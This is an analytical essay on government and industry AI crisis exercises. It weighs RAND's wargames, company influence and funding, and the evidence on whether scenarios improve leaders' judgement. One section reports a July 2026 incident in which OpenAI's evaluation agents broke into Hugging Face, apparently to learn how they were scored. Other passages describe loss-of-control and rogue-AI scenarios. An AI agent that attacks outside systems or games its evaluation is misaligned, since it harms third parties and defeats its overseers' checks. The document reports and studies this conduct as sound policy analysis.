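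Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company "conducts preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* reports that Anthropic declined to comment.

OpenAI confirmed much less than the headlines suggest. Many large firms rehearse emergencies, and OpenAI did not say in its statement that its teams also rehearse a political backlash. That claim comes from Axios's reporting, and the coverage includes no scenario document, list of participants or after-action report. The prediction that a major event will occur within six to 12 months is only the opinion of unnamed industry insiders.

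Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of the Axios story, says that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. If this account is accurate, executives believe that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to shape the laws that leaders will turn to after the first catastrophe. They also expect Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, to try to shut down AI quickly and run into difficulties, partly because so much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure.

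For much the same reason, RAND advises officials to prepare before a shock. If companies arrive with a finished draft and the government has none, legislators may well start from the companies' draft. Ministries, unions and campaign groups therefore have good reason to write their own drafts before a crisis.

### Should companies help to plan their own regulation?

The reasons to include companies are mostly practical. They know what their models can do, they employ much of the available talent, and they can restrict access to a model within minutes. Officials who plan without them may rely on a shutdown that is technically impossible. Cibralic and colleagues add that technical progress is outpacing the regulatory cycle, and that many of AI's effects are outside the state's direct control.

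The argument against including companies is that they have a stake in the answer. In a session on the science minister's testing body, for example, developers may sincerely advise her to start with a small team that tests only the models they submit, which is also the cheapest option for them. Companies also learn what worries the government. If they help set the threshold for an emergency meeting, they know which incidents fall just below it.

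Confidentiality makes this worse because it hides where an idea came from. The Future Society recommends, for example, that governments allow companies to share safety information without fear of competition law. This is reasonable because companies could learn from each other's near misses. But it would also suit the companies, and readers cannot tell whether they proposed it.

Companies would still have influence if they were left out, because they can lobby the minister the following week with nobody from civil society there to disagree. Participants in the London session noted that companies voluntarily give national AI safety institutes early access to models, and that this relationship would suffer if the institutes also enforced rules. A government that relies on this access depends on the companies whether or not it invites them to an exercise.

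A better solution is to limit the companies' role in the session. They could explain in the first hour what is technically possible and answer questions, after which the officials would discuss thresholds and penalties without them. The organisers could also publish the names of the participating organisations, with their consent, and record for each recommendation whether the company participants as a group objected. Individual speakers would remain anonymous, but the minister would know whether those who would bear the cost of a measure had objected to it. Civil society groups may need money to take part on equal terms, because a large company can spare a specialist for the day more easily than a small charity.

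### Who pays, and does it matter?

RAND initiated the Robot Insurgency research itself and paid for it from its operating income and gifts. The philanthropic gifts came from or through Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse and Jaan Tallinn. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* states that donors and grantors have no influence over research findings or recommendations. RAND paid for the 26 games on economic and social effects from its own resources, which include operating income, unrestricted gifts and its investment fund.

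The statement about donors may be entirely accurate, but it does not mention the choice of subject. Several of these donors, including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Critics of this kind of philanthropy worry that it diverts officials' attention from harms that AI already causes, such as unfair decisions about jobs or benefits. A donor who wanted ministers to take rogue AI seriously could achieve this just by paying for exercises about it, without altering any findings, because the choice of futures can determine which policy comes out best.

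Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI because, although it is unclear how this might happen, people often describe the potential harm as very large. That is a respectable reason, and nothing suggests that a donor asked for this focus. The donors may simply have supported researchers who already shared their concerns. RAND's programme also covers more than rogue AI, including 26 games about jobs, taxes and corporate power. Outsiders could better judge the effect of the money if RAND published the scenarios it had considered and rejected, and each donor's share of the budget.

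Organisers with a cause have a similar conflict of interest. The Future of Life Institute both funded the Capitol forum and was a partner in it, although the report says its views are the authors' own. Three months before its London session, The Future Society co-presented a campaign at the United Nations for international "red lines" on AI. Participants in London disagreed about whether companies should have to anticipate incidents or whether rules should follow evidence of actual harm, and some called the first approach burdensome and speculative. The Future Society is entitled to recommend the first approach, as its report does, but a minister should read that recommendation as the organisers' judgement and not as the outcome of the debate.

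A ministry that pays for an exercise itself avoids outside money, but it also decides whether anyone else can read the results, including any finding that its crisis plan failed.

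## What have the sessions found, and how far can the findings be trusted?

RAND's exercises are the best place to look for patterns because its researchers have used much the same format for many different crises. The table lists the sets of sessions they have reported on, including the Robot Insurgency and FlowGPT exercises.

| Subject or scenario | Sessions | Played or published |
|---|---|---|
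| Loss of control (five scenarios) | 26 | Played June 2025 to February 2026 |
| Economic and social effects (two scenarios) | 26 | Played April 2025 to May 2026 |
| Games in Europe or on European scenarios | 17 | Played October 2025 to February 2026 |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Published April 2026 |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | Played June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | Played 2025 |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Published October 2025 |
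| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Played from spring 2025 |
| FlowGPT, in three countries | 3 | Published July 2026 |

The rows add up to 105 sessions, but some are probably counted more than once. The loss-of-control games that RAND analysed used five scenarios: Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Remote Control, and one about energy on the Korean Peninsula. Business and Civil Society also appears in the report on economic effects, and Cyber Surprise has its own report. The European Energy games may be among the 17 that RAND counts as European. When two of these reports share a theme, they may therefore be describing the same session.

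Even 105 sessions would be roughly half, at most, of the hundreds that RAND says it has run.

### What players keep asking for

Four of the scenarios need a short introduction:

- Viral Uplift: an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.
- Cyber Surprise: China builds an AI system that repairs software flaws so quickly that American spies start to lose their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, as well as Taiwan. The evidence points to Beijing but is inconclusive.
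- Societal Warfare: China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' grievances about AI, then turns to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.
- Two Moonshots: China decides to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached it already and asks the government for support.

Players had trouble with attribution in Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare. In Societal Warfare, they struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage in time to respond usefully, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*.

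*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players had to judge two technical claims, one implied by China's timetable and one made by the American company. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, which resembles the call for independent testing in the FlowGPT exercises and the economic games. In Cyber Surprise, players lacked good information even about how far comparable American models had progressed.

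Thresholds also recur, but they mean different things in different sessions. The European officials wanted to know when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. The players in Viral Uplift debated thresholds for escalation and deterrence, which concern how a country treats its enemies. The economic games led to a proposal for a threshold of job losses that would release emergency money. Treating these as three endorsements of the same idea would overstate the agreement, since a government could adopt any one without the other two.

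RAND's researchers set out to collect requests for playbooks, so what players wanted in the playbooks is more informative than the fact that they asked for them. In Cyber Surprise, players wanted guidance on protecting infrastructure, limiting economic disruption and working with allies. In Two Moonshots, they wanted a framework for dealings between the government and AI companies as AI becomes more powerful.

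Players also wanted channels to other countries. In Societal Warfare, RAND concluded that the United States and its allies could respond better if they attributed attacks jointly, but that they lack the mechanisms to do so. The players in Robot Insurgency also wanted a back channel to China, even though they had just discussed whether China was attacking them. That makes their request more interesting than the calls for closer work with allies, which are unlikely to surprise a foreign ministry.

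### Where players disagreed

Two Moonshots produced the clearest split among players. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Predd and colleagues trace much of this to the factual question of whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought so favoured a more aggressive response, one too fast for the government's normal procedures. Their view of how much time was left depended on how they defined AGI. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether to confront China because they defined AGI differently, and a facilitator could find that out by asking for their definitions.

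In Viral Uplift, Shenk and colleagues identify similar disputed judgements. Players had to decide whether AI merely makes biological attacks easier or changes the threat altogether, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Restricting models protects against attackers nobody has identified yet, but slows scientists who use the same models to develop medicines.

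The players in Cyber Surprise were ready to escalate. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter summary of RAND's report on six sessions, says that many argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or exploiting American access to Chinese networks while it lasted. Others raised the possibility of acquiring the model through an intelligence operation. Several reasoned that the United States had to use its access or lose it, and feared that the balance of power was about to shift permanently.

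Readers can't tell from the word "many" whether any group as a whole would have advised the president to attack. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players in all four runs wanted to cooperate with China once they learned that AI agents were responsible. The difference probably has more to do with the two scenarios than with any settled view of China among the players.

### What the scenario settles in advance

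The organisers of Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity and asked who was responsible, so every group was almost certain to discuss attribution. Readers can test the other scenarios in the same way by asking what the organisers built into the crisis, which requests were bound to follow, and what the players were left to decide.

| Scenario | Built into the crisis | Almost bound to follow | Left open |
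|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Nobody knows who attacked | Calls for faster attribution | Whether citizens should destroy dangerous machines |
| Cyber Surprise | American access to Chinese networks is vanishing | Calls for better intelligence | Whether to attack before the access is gone |
| Two Moonshots | Two unverified claims about AGI | Calls for a way to check them | Whether to race China or seek an understanding |
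| Viral Uplift | A virus has already escaped | Calls for biological surveillance | Whether to restrict models or pursue attackers |
| FlowGPT | The government has only the developer's risk assessment | Calls for independent testing | Whether to share intelligence with adversaries |

The columns of requests and open questions match, respectively, what recurs and what divides players, closely enough to raise doubts about the findings. Much of the agreement across RAND's reports concerns matters the organisers had already decided for the players, so readers can learn more about the players from their disagreements.

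Participants may be right to ask for something even if the scenario made the request inevitable. If real attackers are hard to trace and real developers are slow to share what they know, governments do need testers and a way to attribute attacks. But the evidence for those premises has to come from outside the game. The FlowGPT exercises give the science minister no new reason to believe that developers withhold information, because the organisers assumed it.

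The ranking of needs has the same weakness. Players in Viral Uplift named biological surveillance and early warning as the highest priority, which is sensible in a pandemic. But players facing a cyberattack would hardly have put surveillance first, so the ranking does not show that it should come ahead of the minister's testing body.

RAND reports that players in Societal Warfare found hostile messages succeeded because the people they targeted already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because the messages were convincing. This may well be true, but it is especially hard to establish through a game. The players were acting as members of the National Security Council, and the organisers had written the campaign and its effects. Showing such messages to ordinary people in an experiment would be a much better test.

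Some findings are arguments, which can be judged without a representative sample of players. For example, players pointed out that the United States could not easily mobilise against China and seek its help in the same week. Anyone could check this reasoning even if only one player in one session had offered it.

### What four sessions out of four can show

Other findings are about frequency, such as "players in all exercises wanted this", and their reliability depends on the number of sessions. If a share *p* of all the groups RAND might have recruited would raise a theme, the chance that four independent groups all raise it is *p*⁴, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.47. A theme that comes up in all four runs of a scenario is therefore compatible, at 95% one-sided confidence, with a true rate as low as 47%. If it came up in ten out of ten runs, that lower bound would be 74%.

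The true rate here is the share of similar groups that would raise the theme in the same scenario. No number of sessions can establish the share of governments that would need what the theme describes in a real crisis.

Even the 47% holds only if the sessions were independent, and RAND's were not. One research team designed the four runs and wrote them up, and its guests suggested further guests. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action between runs, to sharpen the discussion. This improves the sessions, but what the first group said could then influence what the organisers put to the fourth. If a facilitator's prompts bring up a theme every time, its appearance in four sessions is little more evidence than its appearance in one.

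Prompted themes that appear everywhere may therefore deserve less attention than unprompted ones that appear once or twice. Players in only one of the four Robot Insurgency runs doubted that telecommunications would still work. That result is very weak evidence of how common the worry is, but it is still a good reason for a government to check whether its emergency communications would survive.

### Who played, and who chose the themes

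The choice of players can change the outcome more than the number of sessions. RAND has had evidence of this since the 1950s, when its mathematics and social science divisions held the first political-military simulations, the "Cold War Games". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists showed restraint. The contrast shows that one organisation could get opposite answers to the same problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the players, because the two divisions may also have set up their games differently.

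The Societal Warfare players included law students as well as former federal officials, academics and RAND researchers. They were slow to agree on an attribution, but that is weak evidence of how fast a real National Security Council would be, since its members have staff, classified intelligence and some practice.

After the session, analysts decide which remarks count as themes. For Societal Warfare and the economic games, notetakers used a standard template, which makes sessions easier to compare but may leave little room for points that don't fit its headings. In the economic games, RAND then used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, and reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. Such a tool can process 26 sets of notes consistently, but it could also obscure a minority view, and a reviewer may not notice what is missing from a fluent summary.

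RAND could deal with much of this with little extra work. Two analysts could sort the same notes independently, and RAND could publish how often they agreed and in how many sessions each theme arose.

Recommendations are further removed from what the players said and did. The Societal Warfare report recommends export controls and more diverse supply chains as ways to strengthen cooperation with allies, but neither appears among its key takeaways from play. They may be good policies, but a minister who assumes the players wanted them is mistaking the researchers' judgement for the players'.

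### Escalation without retaliation

RAND Europe lists as a basic characteristic of games that their results "do not directly impact the real world." Players can therefore suggest actions they would never authorize in real life. This matters most for the escalation in Cyber Surprise. Someone who proposes sabotaging a Chinese AI system in a two-hour exercise does not have to deal with the Chinese government's anger. The game doesn't simulate China's reaction to that proposal either, because RAND writes the second turn in advance.

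The direction of the bias is not obvious. Real leaders may be more careful than participants in an exercise because real people could die, or more aggressive because voters are frightened and opponents accuse them of weakness. An exercise among analysts reproduces neither pressure.

A strategy game would be a better way to study escalation because a rival team can retaliate. RAND has begun playing one called Breakwater to study when competitors in an AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, and how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect players' willingness to take risks. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) calls the results of early plays "initial observations and hypotheses", a description that would also suit most of the findings in this field.

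### What the designers claim for their games

The designers can fairly reply that much of this criticism misses the point of the exercises. Girven writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues present games as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter, and say that their list of capabilities is not exhaustive. On this view, a session succeeds if it produces a question or an option that nobody had considered, and sampling theory is little help in judging that.

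The reply works for questions and options, but not for statements about which capability matters most. The designers also sometimes claim that the sessions do more than prepare people. Girven also describes the sessions as a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI, and says they reveal how the quality of decisions changes as technology accelerates. To measure that quality, he would need a standard for a good decision, which is hard to set when nobody knows what would have worked. Smith and colleagues hope that enough runs of one scenario will let them judge which policies are best. More runs would reduce the uncertainty in the *p*⁴ calculation, but they would also repeat whatever the organisers had built into the crisis.

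Changing the scenario would address that problem. Smith and colleagues have proposed reruns. If players in those reruns can trace the attack and still disagree about China as much as before, the original dispute was about something other than the attack's origin. *Red Kraken*, from the US think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suggests varying warning time, the order of attacks, cooperation from companies and the risk of escalation.

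For the minister, the most useful assumption to vary is how far companies cooperate. In FlowGPT, the developer's risk assessment might be biased. The organisers could run another version in which the developer provides a complete and accurate assessment within an hour. If officials still asked for independent testers because they could not know that the assessment was accurate, their request would not depend on the developer being unhelpful. If they no longer asked for testers, a law requiring prompt disclosure might serve the minister better than a testing body.

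Organisers could also change the countries involved. A version of Two Moonshots in which Japan announces the $200 billion programme would help separate players' views on AGI from their views on China.

### A comparison with the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Smith and colleagues published their Robot Insurgency report in October 2025, so they could not have fitted their findings to the incident.

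According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published on 26 August, the research organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

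The exercises were right that an attack by AI agents can go unattributed for days. The organisers had assumed this, but outside evidence supports it. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, roughly as long as the players in Robot Insurgency have to wait in the story. The European officials' worry about depending on developers also looks justified, because OpenAI itself made the identification and METR's account came more than five weeks later.

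Other expectations matched the real incident poorly. Unlike the agents in Robot Insurgency, the real ones attacked a single company and had an operator that could act to contain them. METR could also suggest why they attacked, which seems mainly to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored. Players had discussed electromagnetic pulse weapons and the psychology of a rogue AI, but in July the developer's own records and people able to interpret them were probably more useful.

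The timing also complicates the case for faster attribution. The attack ended three days before Hugging Face disclosed it, so even a government that named the culprit within an hour of the announcement would have been too late to stop it. Quick attribution might still have helped to prevent a second attack or a mistaken accusation against another country.

RAND had nine scenarios by autumn 2025, so it is not very surprising that one of them resembled a later incident, and one match is poor evidence that RAND's researchers can predict crises. The mismatches are more useful to someone writing a plan. Ministers would probably not have met over Hugging Face under a threshold based on interrupted emergency care. If the science minister's testers could examine only models already on the market, they could not have seen an evaluation inside OpenAI. To notice the problem early, they would have needed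 to know how companies use their most powerful models internally, and The Future Society had recommended that developers document this use.

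## Do scenarios and exercises change how leaders judge?

A session might improve the judgement of the people who attend even if it produces no reliable findings about the world. Researchers have tested this in experiments since at least the early 1990s, though mostly on topics other than AI.

Several of the studies used students. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios change how confident people are in their estimates, and Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked a similar question. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, looked at bias and decision quality.

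Two other projects used experts. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) examined three workshops at US transport agencies. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine possible futures for Canada and Japan, and described the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the book on Econlib (2006).

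| Study | Participants | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students | Give ranges for figures such as profit margins | Their own earlier ranges | Ranges widened |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology undergraduates | Forecast social trends over five decades | A control group | Confidence rose |
| Meissner and Wulf | 252 graduate management students | Make strategic decisions | Traditional planning tools | Less bias, better self-reported decisions |
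| Tetlock, in Econlib's summary | Political experts | Give probabilities for possible futures | Their own earlier probabilities | Total for Canada rose from about 100% to 158% |
| Phadnis and colleagues, port workshop | Freight executives, planners and other experts | Judge 15 investments | Their own earlier answers | 69% of judgements changed; average confidence stayed at 81% |
| Phadnis and colleagues, federal workshop | 27 experts | Choose strategies for 13 types of infrastructure | Their own earlier answers | Least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% of choices |

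### Wider ranges and vivid stories

People tend to be too sure of their estimates. When they give a range they are 90% certain contains the true figure, it does so only about half the time, according to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008). In a dissertation on the subject, Haran describes this as the hardest form of overconfidence to correct.

Scenarios could help by widening the range of outcomes people consider. A science minister who has only pictured steady progress will give a narrow range when estimating the share of her ministry's work that AI could do by 2030. If she spends a morning on a scenario where progress stalls and an afternoon on one where it runs away, she has concrete reasons to lower the bottom of her range and raise the top.

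But vivid detail also makes a scenario easier to picture, and people tend to mistake that ease for likelihood. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company builds AGI by 2030, a 25% chance that the system escapes once built, and a 20% chance that it seizes factories if it escapes. The chance of an escape is 5%, and the chance of an escape followed by seized factories is only 1%. A reader may still think the second story is more likely because it has more detail, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

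Schoemaker argues that scenario planning appears to work by using one bias to offset another. People tend to judge a detailed story more likely than a less specific one (the conjunction fallacy), so vivid scenarios make neglected futures seem more likely, which offsets overconfidence. If he is right, an organiser cannot simply remove the vivid detail and still expect leaders to consider as wide a range of outcomes, because the detail helps to widen that range.

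Whether people's judgement improves then depends on where they started. A treasury secretary who gives rapid progress a 1% chance because he has never thought about it may end up closer to the truth, while an official who attended because she was already worried may overshoot. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that both experts and professional forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so a push towards expecting faster progress would probably have improved many people's judgement in recent years. This doesn't justify raising the probability of every alarming future, since AI can become much more capable without escaping human control or starting a war.

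### When four futures add up to 150%

In Tetlock's exercise, the experts' probabilities initially added up to about 100%. After thinking through the scenarios, they judged every outcome more likely. They had followed increasingly specific paths to Canada's disintegration, such as one in which Quebec secedes and Alberta considers joining the United States. Tetlock writes that this makes it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

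The same thing could happen to the minister. In this invented example, a facilitator asks her how likely each of four futures for 2030 is, when exactly one of them must occur. He asks about them one at a time, so neither he nor the minister notices what her probabilities add up to.

| AI in 2030 | Before the workshop | After | After, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely more capable than now | 25% | 30% | 20% |
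| More capable, but short of AGI | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| AGI or beyond, under human control | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| AGI or beyond, under nobody's control | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 150% | 100% |

Her new probabilities can't all be right. Suppose she buys four tickets, one for each future, and each pays €100 if its future occurs. She pays the prices her probabilities imply: €30, €60, €30 and €30, or €150 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses €50 whatever happens.

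She rescales the probabilities by dividing each one by 1.5. She had thought a stall had become more likely, but she then sees that it has become less likely relative to the other futures, with its share falling from 25% to 20%.

Rescaling makes the numbers consistent, but it corrects her estimates only if she exaggerated the probability of every future in the same proportion. If the organisers presented uncontrolled AI with a gripping video and the stall with two dull paragraphs, she probably exaggerated the probability of uncontrolled AI more. Even the rescaled 20% is four times her original 5%. Unless someone at the workshop gave her a good reason to think uncontrolled AI more likely, she should probably go back to about 5%.

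A facilitator can catch the basic error by asking for all four probabilities together. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a forecasting project that gave participants less than an hour of training a year, in either scenario development or probabilistic reasoning. The scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Collins considers this project a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases worked.

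Tetlock's experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is partly unavoidable, because only one of several exclusive futures can occur, so someone who raises all the probabilities will mostly raise the wrong ones. More worryingly, the people most prone to the error were topic specialists who were also "foxes", open-minded thinkers who generally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. An open-minded AI specialist may therefore need the arithmetic check more than a stubborn generalist.

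### Experts with real investments to judge

The transport workshops come closer to the minister's situation because the host agencies intended to use the results in their planning. A few days before the first two workshops, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. At the workshop, each expert read one scenario, discussed it with a group and answered the same questions again. In the afternoon the groups compared their conclusions, and the experts answered a third time.

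Most judgements changed, but confidence rose in some and fell in others, so the average hardly moved. The direction depended partly on the scenario. At the port, 47% of changed judgements became more favourable and 53% became less favourable. When a group considered an investment useful in its scenario, the share that became more favourable was 63%. When a group considered an investment wasteful, the share that became less favourable was 69%.

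Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, and people who answer the same question twice, a few days apart, may give different answers anyway. That could explain many of the changes, but it doesn't so easily explain why they tended to follow the scenario. The experts had also just voted on the same investments by placing poker chips on a shared sheet, so some may have stuck to their votes. But the researchers assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation, which made it unlikely that everyone who already favoured railways would end up in the same group.

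After one scenario, experts changed about 36% of the judgements they had held with the highest confidence, compared with roughly three-quarters of the others. Part of this gap arises because someone who is already completely certain can't become more so. But a leader who has defended a position on AI for years may be similarly hard to persuade.

At the federal workshop, the experts chose among four strategies that ranged from carrying out specific projects to allocating funds without naming projects. As support for specific projects fell, support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. This result is directly relevant to the minister's decision because one of her options is a small testing team that can expand later.

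The result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treats the 27 experts' 351 answers as independent. The experts also read in the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. A preference for flexibility is an improvement only when waiting does little harm. If AI advances quickly, the small team may expand too late.

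### Who writes the scenarios

Scenarios made Schoemaker's students less confident and Kuhn and Sniezek's students more confident. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group, or because his students knew more about the subjects they were judging. The results may also differ because Schoemaker's students had to write their own scenarios, while Kuhn and Sniezek gave scenarios to their students. People may see a future they imagined themselves as a reason for doubt, but treat a researcher's scenario as information.

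Most organisers of AI sessions supply the scenarios. This could make participants surer of their forecasts, when the aim is to make them more open to surprise. Organisers could reduce this risk by asking participants to sketch at least one future before they read the background paper.

The background paper can influence them too. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduate students were shown real but biased views of the business environment. These views dramatically changed how they saw the future and developed their scenarios. An organiser who opens a workshop with three alarming news stories about AI may have a similar effect, even if every story is true.

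Adding an opposite scenario is only a partial remedy. In both experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast product demand or a stock index assuming that a best or worst case came true. Those who had also seen the opposite case gave more extreme forecasts. Pairing a rogue superintelligence scenario with one in which AI progress stalls helps officials see how the ranking of policies changes, but it may also make them expect even worse consequences from the superintelligence.

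In some tasks people may do better without scenarios. *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* reports an experiment in which people forecast product demand, some from past sales figures alone and others with scenarios as well. The scenarios could make both forecasts and production decisions worse. The minister has no long record of AI crises to consult, so she has less evidence for a scenario to distract her from.

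Meissner and Wulf's results are more encouraging. They found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A minister with this bias might, for example, fund testers who catch 80% of dangerous models but turn down testers who miss 20%. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, a useful comparison because a ministry that doesn't use scenarios will still plan in some other way. However, Phadnis and colleagues note that participants rated the quality of their own decisions. People who have just spent hours on a thorough-looking method may rate their decisions highly whether or not those decisions are good.

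### What players of AI games report

Most of the evidence on whether AI exercises change judgement comes from the people who run them. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about an AI race, found that players' beliefs can change a lot, which had not been obvious to them at the start. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players became more open to the idea that AI could transform society and more aware of how uncertain its progress is. They also became somewhat humbler about planning, because other teams kept thwarting their good intentions.

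These observations fit both mechanisms described above. Players who appreciate the uncertainty have probably widened the range of outcomes they consider. Players who find transformative AI more plausible after a concrete story may have done the same, or may have been swayed by the story's vividness. Distinguishing the two would require players' probability estimates from before and after the game.

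The facilitators also noticed that players worried about privacy, disinformation and bias in the early turns and about catastrophic risks later on. This is weak evidence that their beliefs changed, because the AI systems in the game become more powerful each turn and playing well requires players to adjust their concerns.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe all this only as the impressions of facilitators who spoke with players during and immediately after games. They announced a more rigorous study based on surveys and interviews. Their 2024 preprint lists a forthcoming evaluation by Lara Mani and colleagues, which does not appear to have come out by October 2026.

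Some players have described how an exercise affected them. Steven Adler wrote that the AI Futures Project's game changed how he thinks about AI risk. His account is presumably accurate, but he already knew the subject well, and people whose views didn't change have less reason to write an essay.

Two projects have collected data from megagames, which are role-playing games for many teams at once. HvA, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, surveyed 28 people about a megagame called Age of Intelligence, but asked only how they experienced it and what they learned. RAi UK, a research programme on responsible AI, adapted its own megagame to collect data and used it in workshops in the UK and Australia. The scenarios involved misinformation, fairness and how far to trust AI recommendations. The players were students, researchers and practitioners, so even good data from these workshops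 would not show how a cabinet minister reacts.

### From students and managers to ministers

Students may be a better stand-in for leaders than they seem, at least in studies of overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues asked IT professionals and University of California, San Diego, students to give ranges for their estimates about the IT industry and the university. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. A long career may therefore not keep a minister from giving ranges that are too narrow.

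Other differences are harder to dismiss. The transport experts were not accountable for their recommendations, whereas a minister has to defend hers in parliament. That could make her think more carefully, or make her unwilling to admit that she has changed her mind. She also has officials who check her ideas, and treasury officials may reject an inflated probability.

Most ministers also know far less about AI than freight executives know about freight. If less certain people change their minds more easily, one session could change a minister's view of AI more than a day of scenarios changed the executives' views on port investments, but the next persuasive visitor could change it back just as easily.

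The experiments tested scenarios, whereas a crisis exercise adds time pressure and a strategy game adds rivals who respond. Both are probably more vivid than a scenario on paper, so they might do more both to widen people's thinking and to distort their probability estimates. Experiments on scenarios can't show which effect would be larger.

They also provide little evidence of how long a change lasts. Phadnis and colleagues gave their final questionnaire on the day of the workshop, and they list the duration of the effect as a question for future research. Suppose an exercise in September raises the minister's support for a testing body by 20 points on a scale of 100, and half of the remaining gain disappears each month. By the end of November, when she has to decide, only five points are left. If she asked her officials for a costed proposal in the first week, however, she will still have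 it when she decides.

This is a good reason to hold the session shortly before the first decision it is meant to influence, or to repeat part of it later. Phadnis and colleagues point out that companies like Shell use scenarios continually, which may affect executives differently from a single workshop.

### Why more concern is not better judgement

Axios reported in 2025 that the Intelligence Rising exercise "validates growing alarm" about a reckless race to adopt unsafe AI. But its designers built it partly to raise awareness of such risks, so it could alarm players whether or not the alarm is justified. Greater concern is a poor measure of an exercise's success because it would rank the most frightening exercise as the best.

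Suppose the minister thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI disaster that would cost €2 billion, an expected loss of €100 million. During an exercise she learns that nobody in government has the legal power to take a data centre offline. She concludes that the disaster would last longer and cost €4 billion. The expected loss doubles to €200 million, so she has good reason to be more concerned.

A colleague starts from the same figures. He learns nothing new about the government's powers, but he finds the story gripping and raises the probability from 5% to 10%. His expected loss also doubles to €200 million. A survey asking both ministers how worried they were about AI would record the same change, although only the first had learned anything.

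Organisers could tell the two cases apart by asking participants, before and after the session, how likely they think each future is, how much damage it would do, and why. For someone who arrived almost certain of disaster, better judgement might mean leaving less worried. Organisers could also give some participants only the stall scenario. If that group left as worried about superintelligence as participants who had spent the day on a scenario about a rogue one, the scenario's content probably did not cause their worry.

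## Do governments and companies act on what exercises show?

Most AI exercises are too recent to compare with a later crisis. Pandemic exercises allow a better test because a pandemic followed and investigators then examined governments' files. For Britain, at least, this makes it possible to check Dougherty's complaint that such exercises neither prompted preparation nor guided the response.

The most detailed record comes from the UK's official COVID-19 Inquiry. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, could compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. Her *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) draws on more than 200 witness statements and the testimony of 68 witnesses to explain how well the country had prepared.

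### What happened to the lessons of Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from health bodies, 13 government departments, the devolved nations, prisons and local emergency planning groups. They worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the UK government's crisis centre, set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the disease would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

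The organisers recorded four main findings and 22 detailed lessons. One finding was that the UK's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. For example, the health service and social care could not expand fast enough, and hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into a care sector that would need a lot of support to take them.

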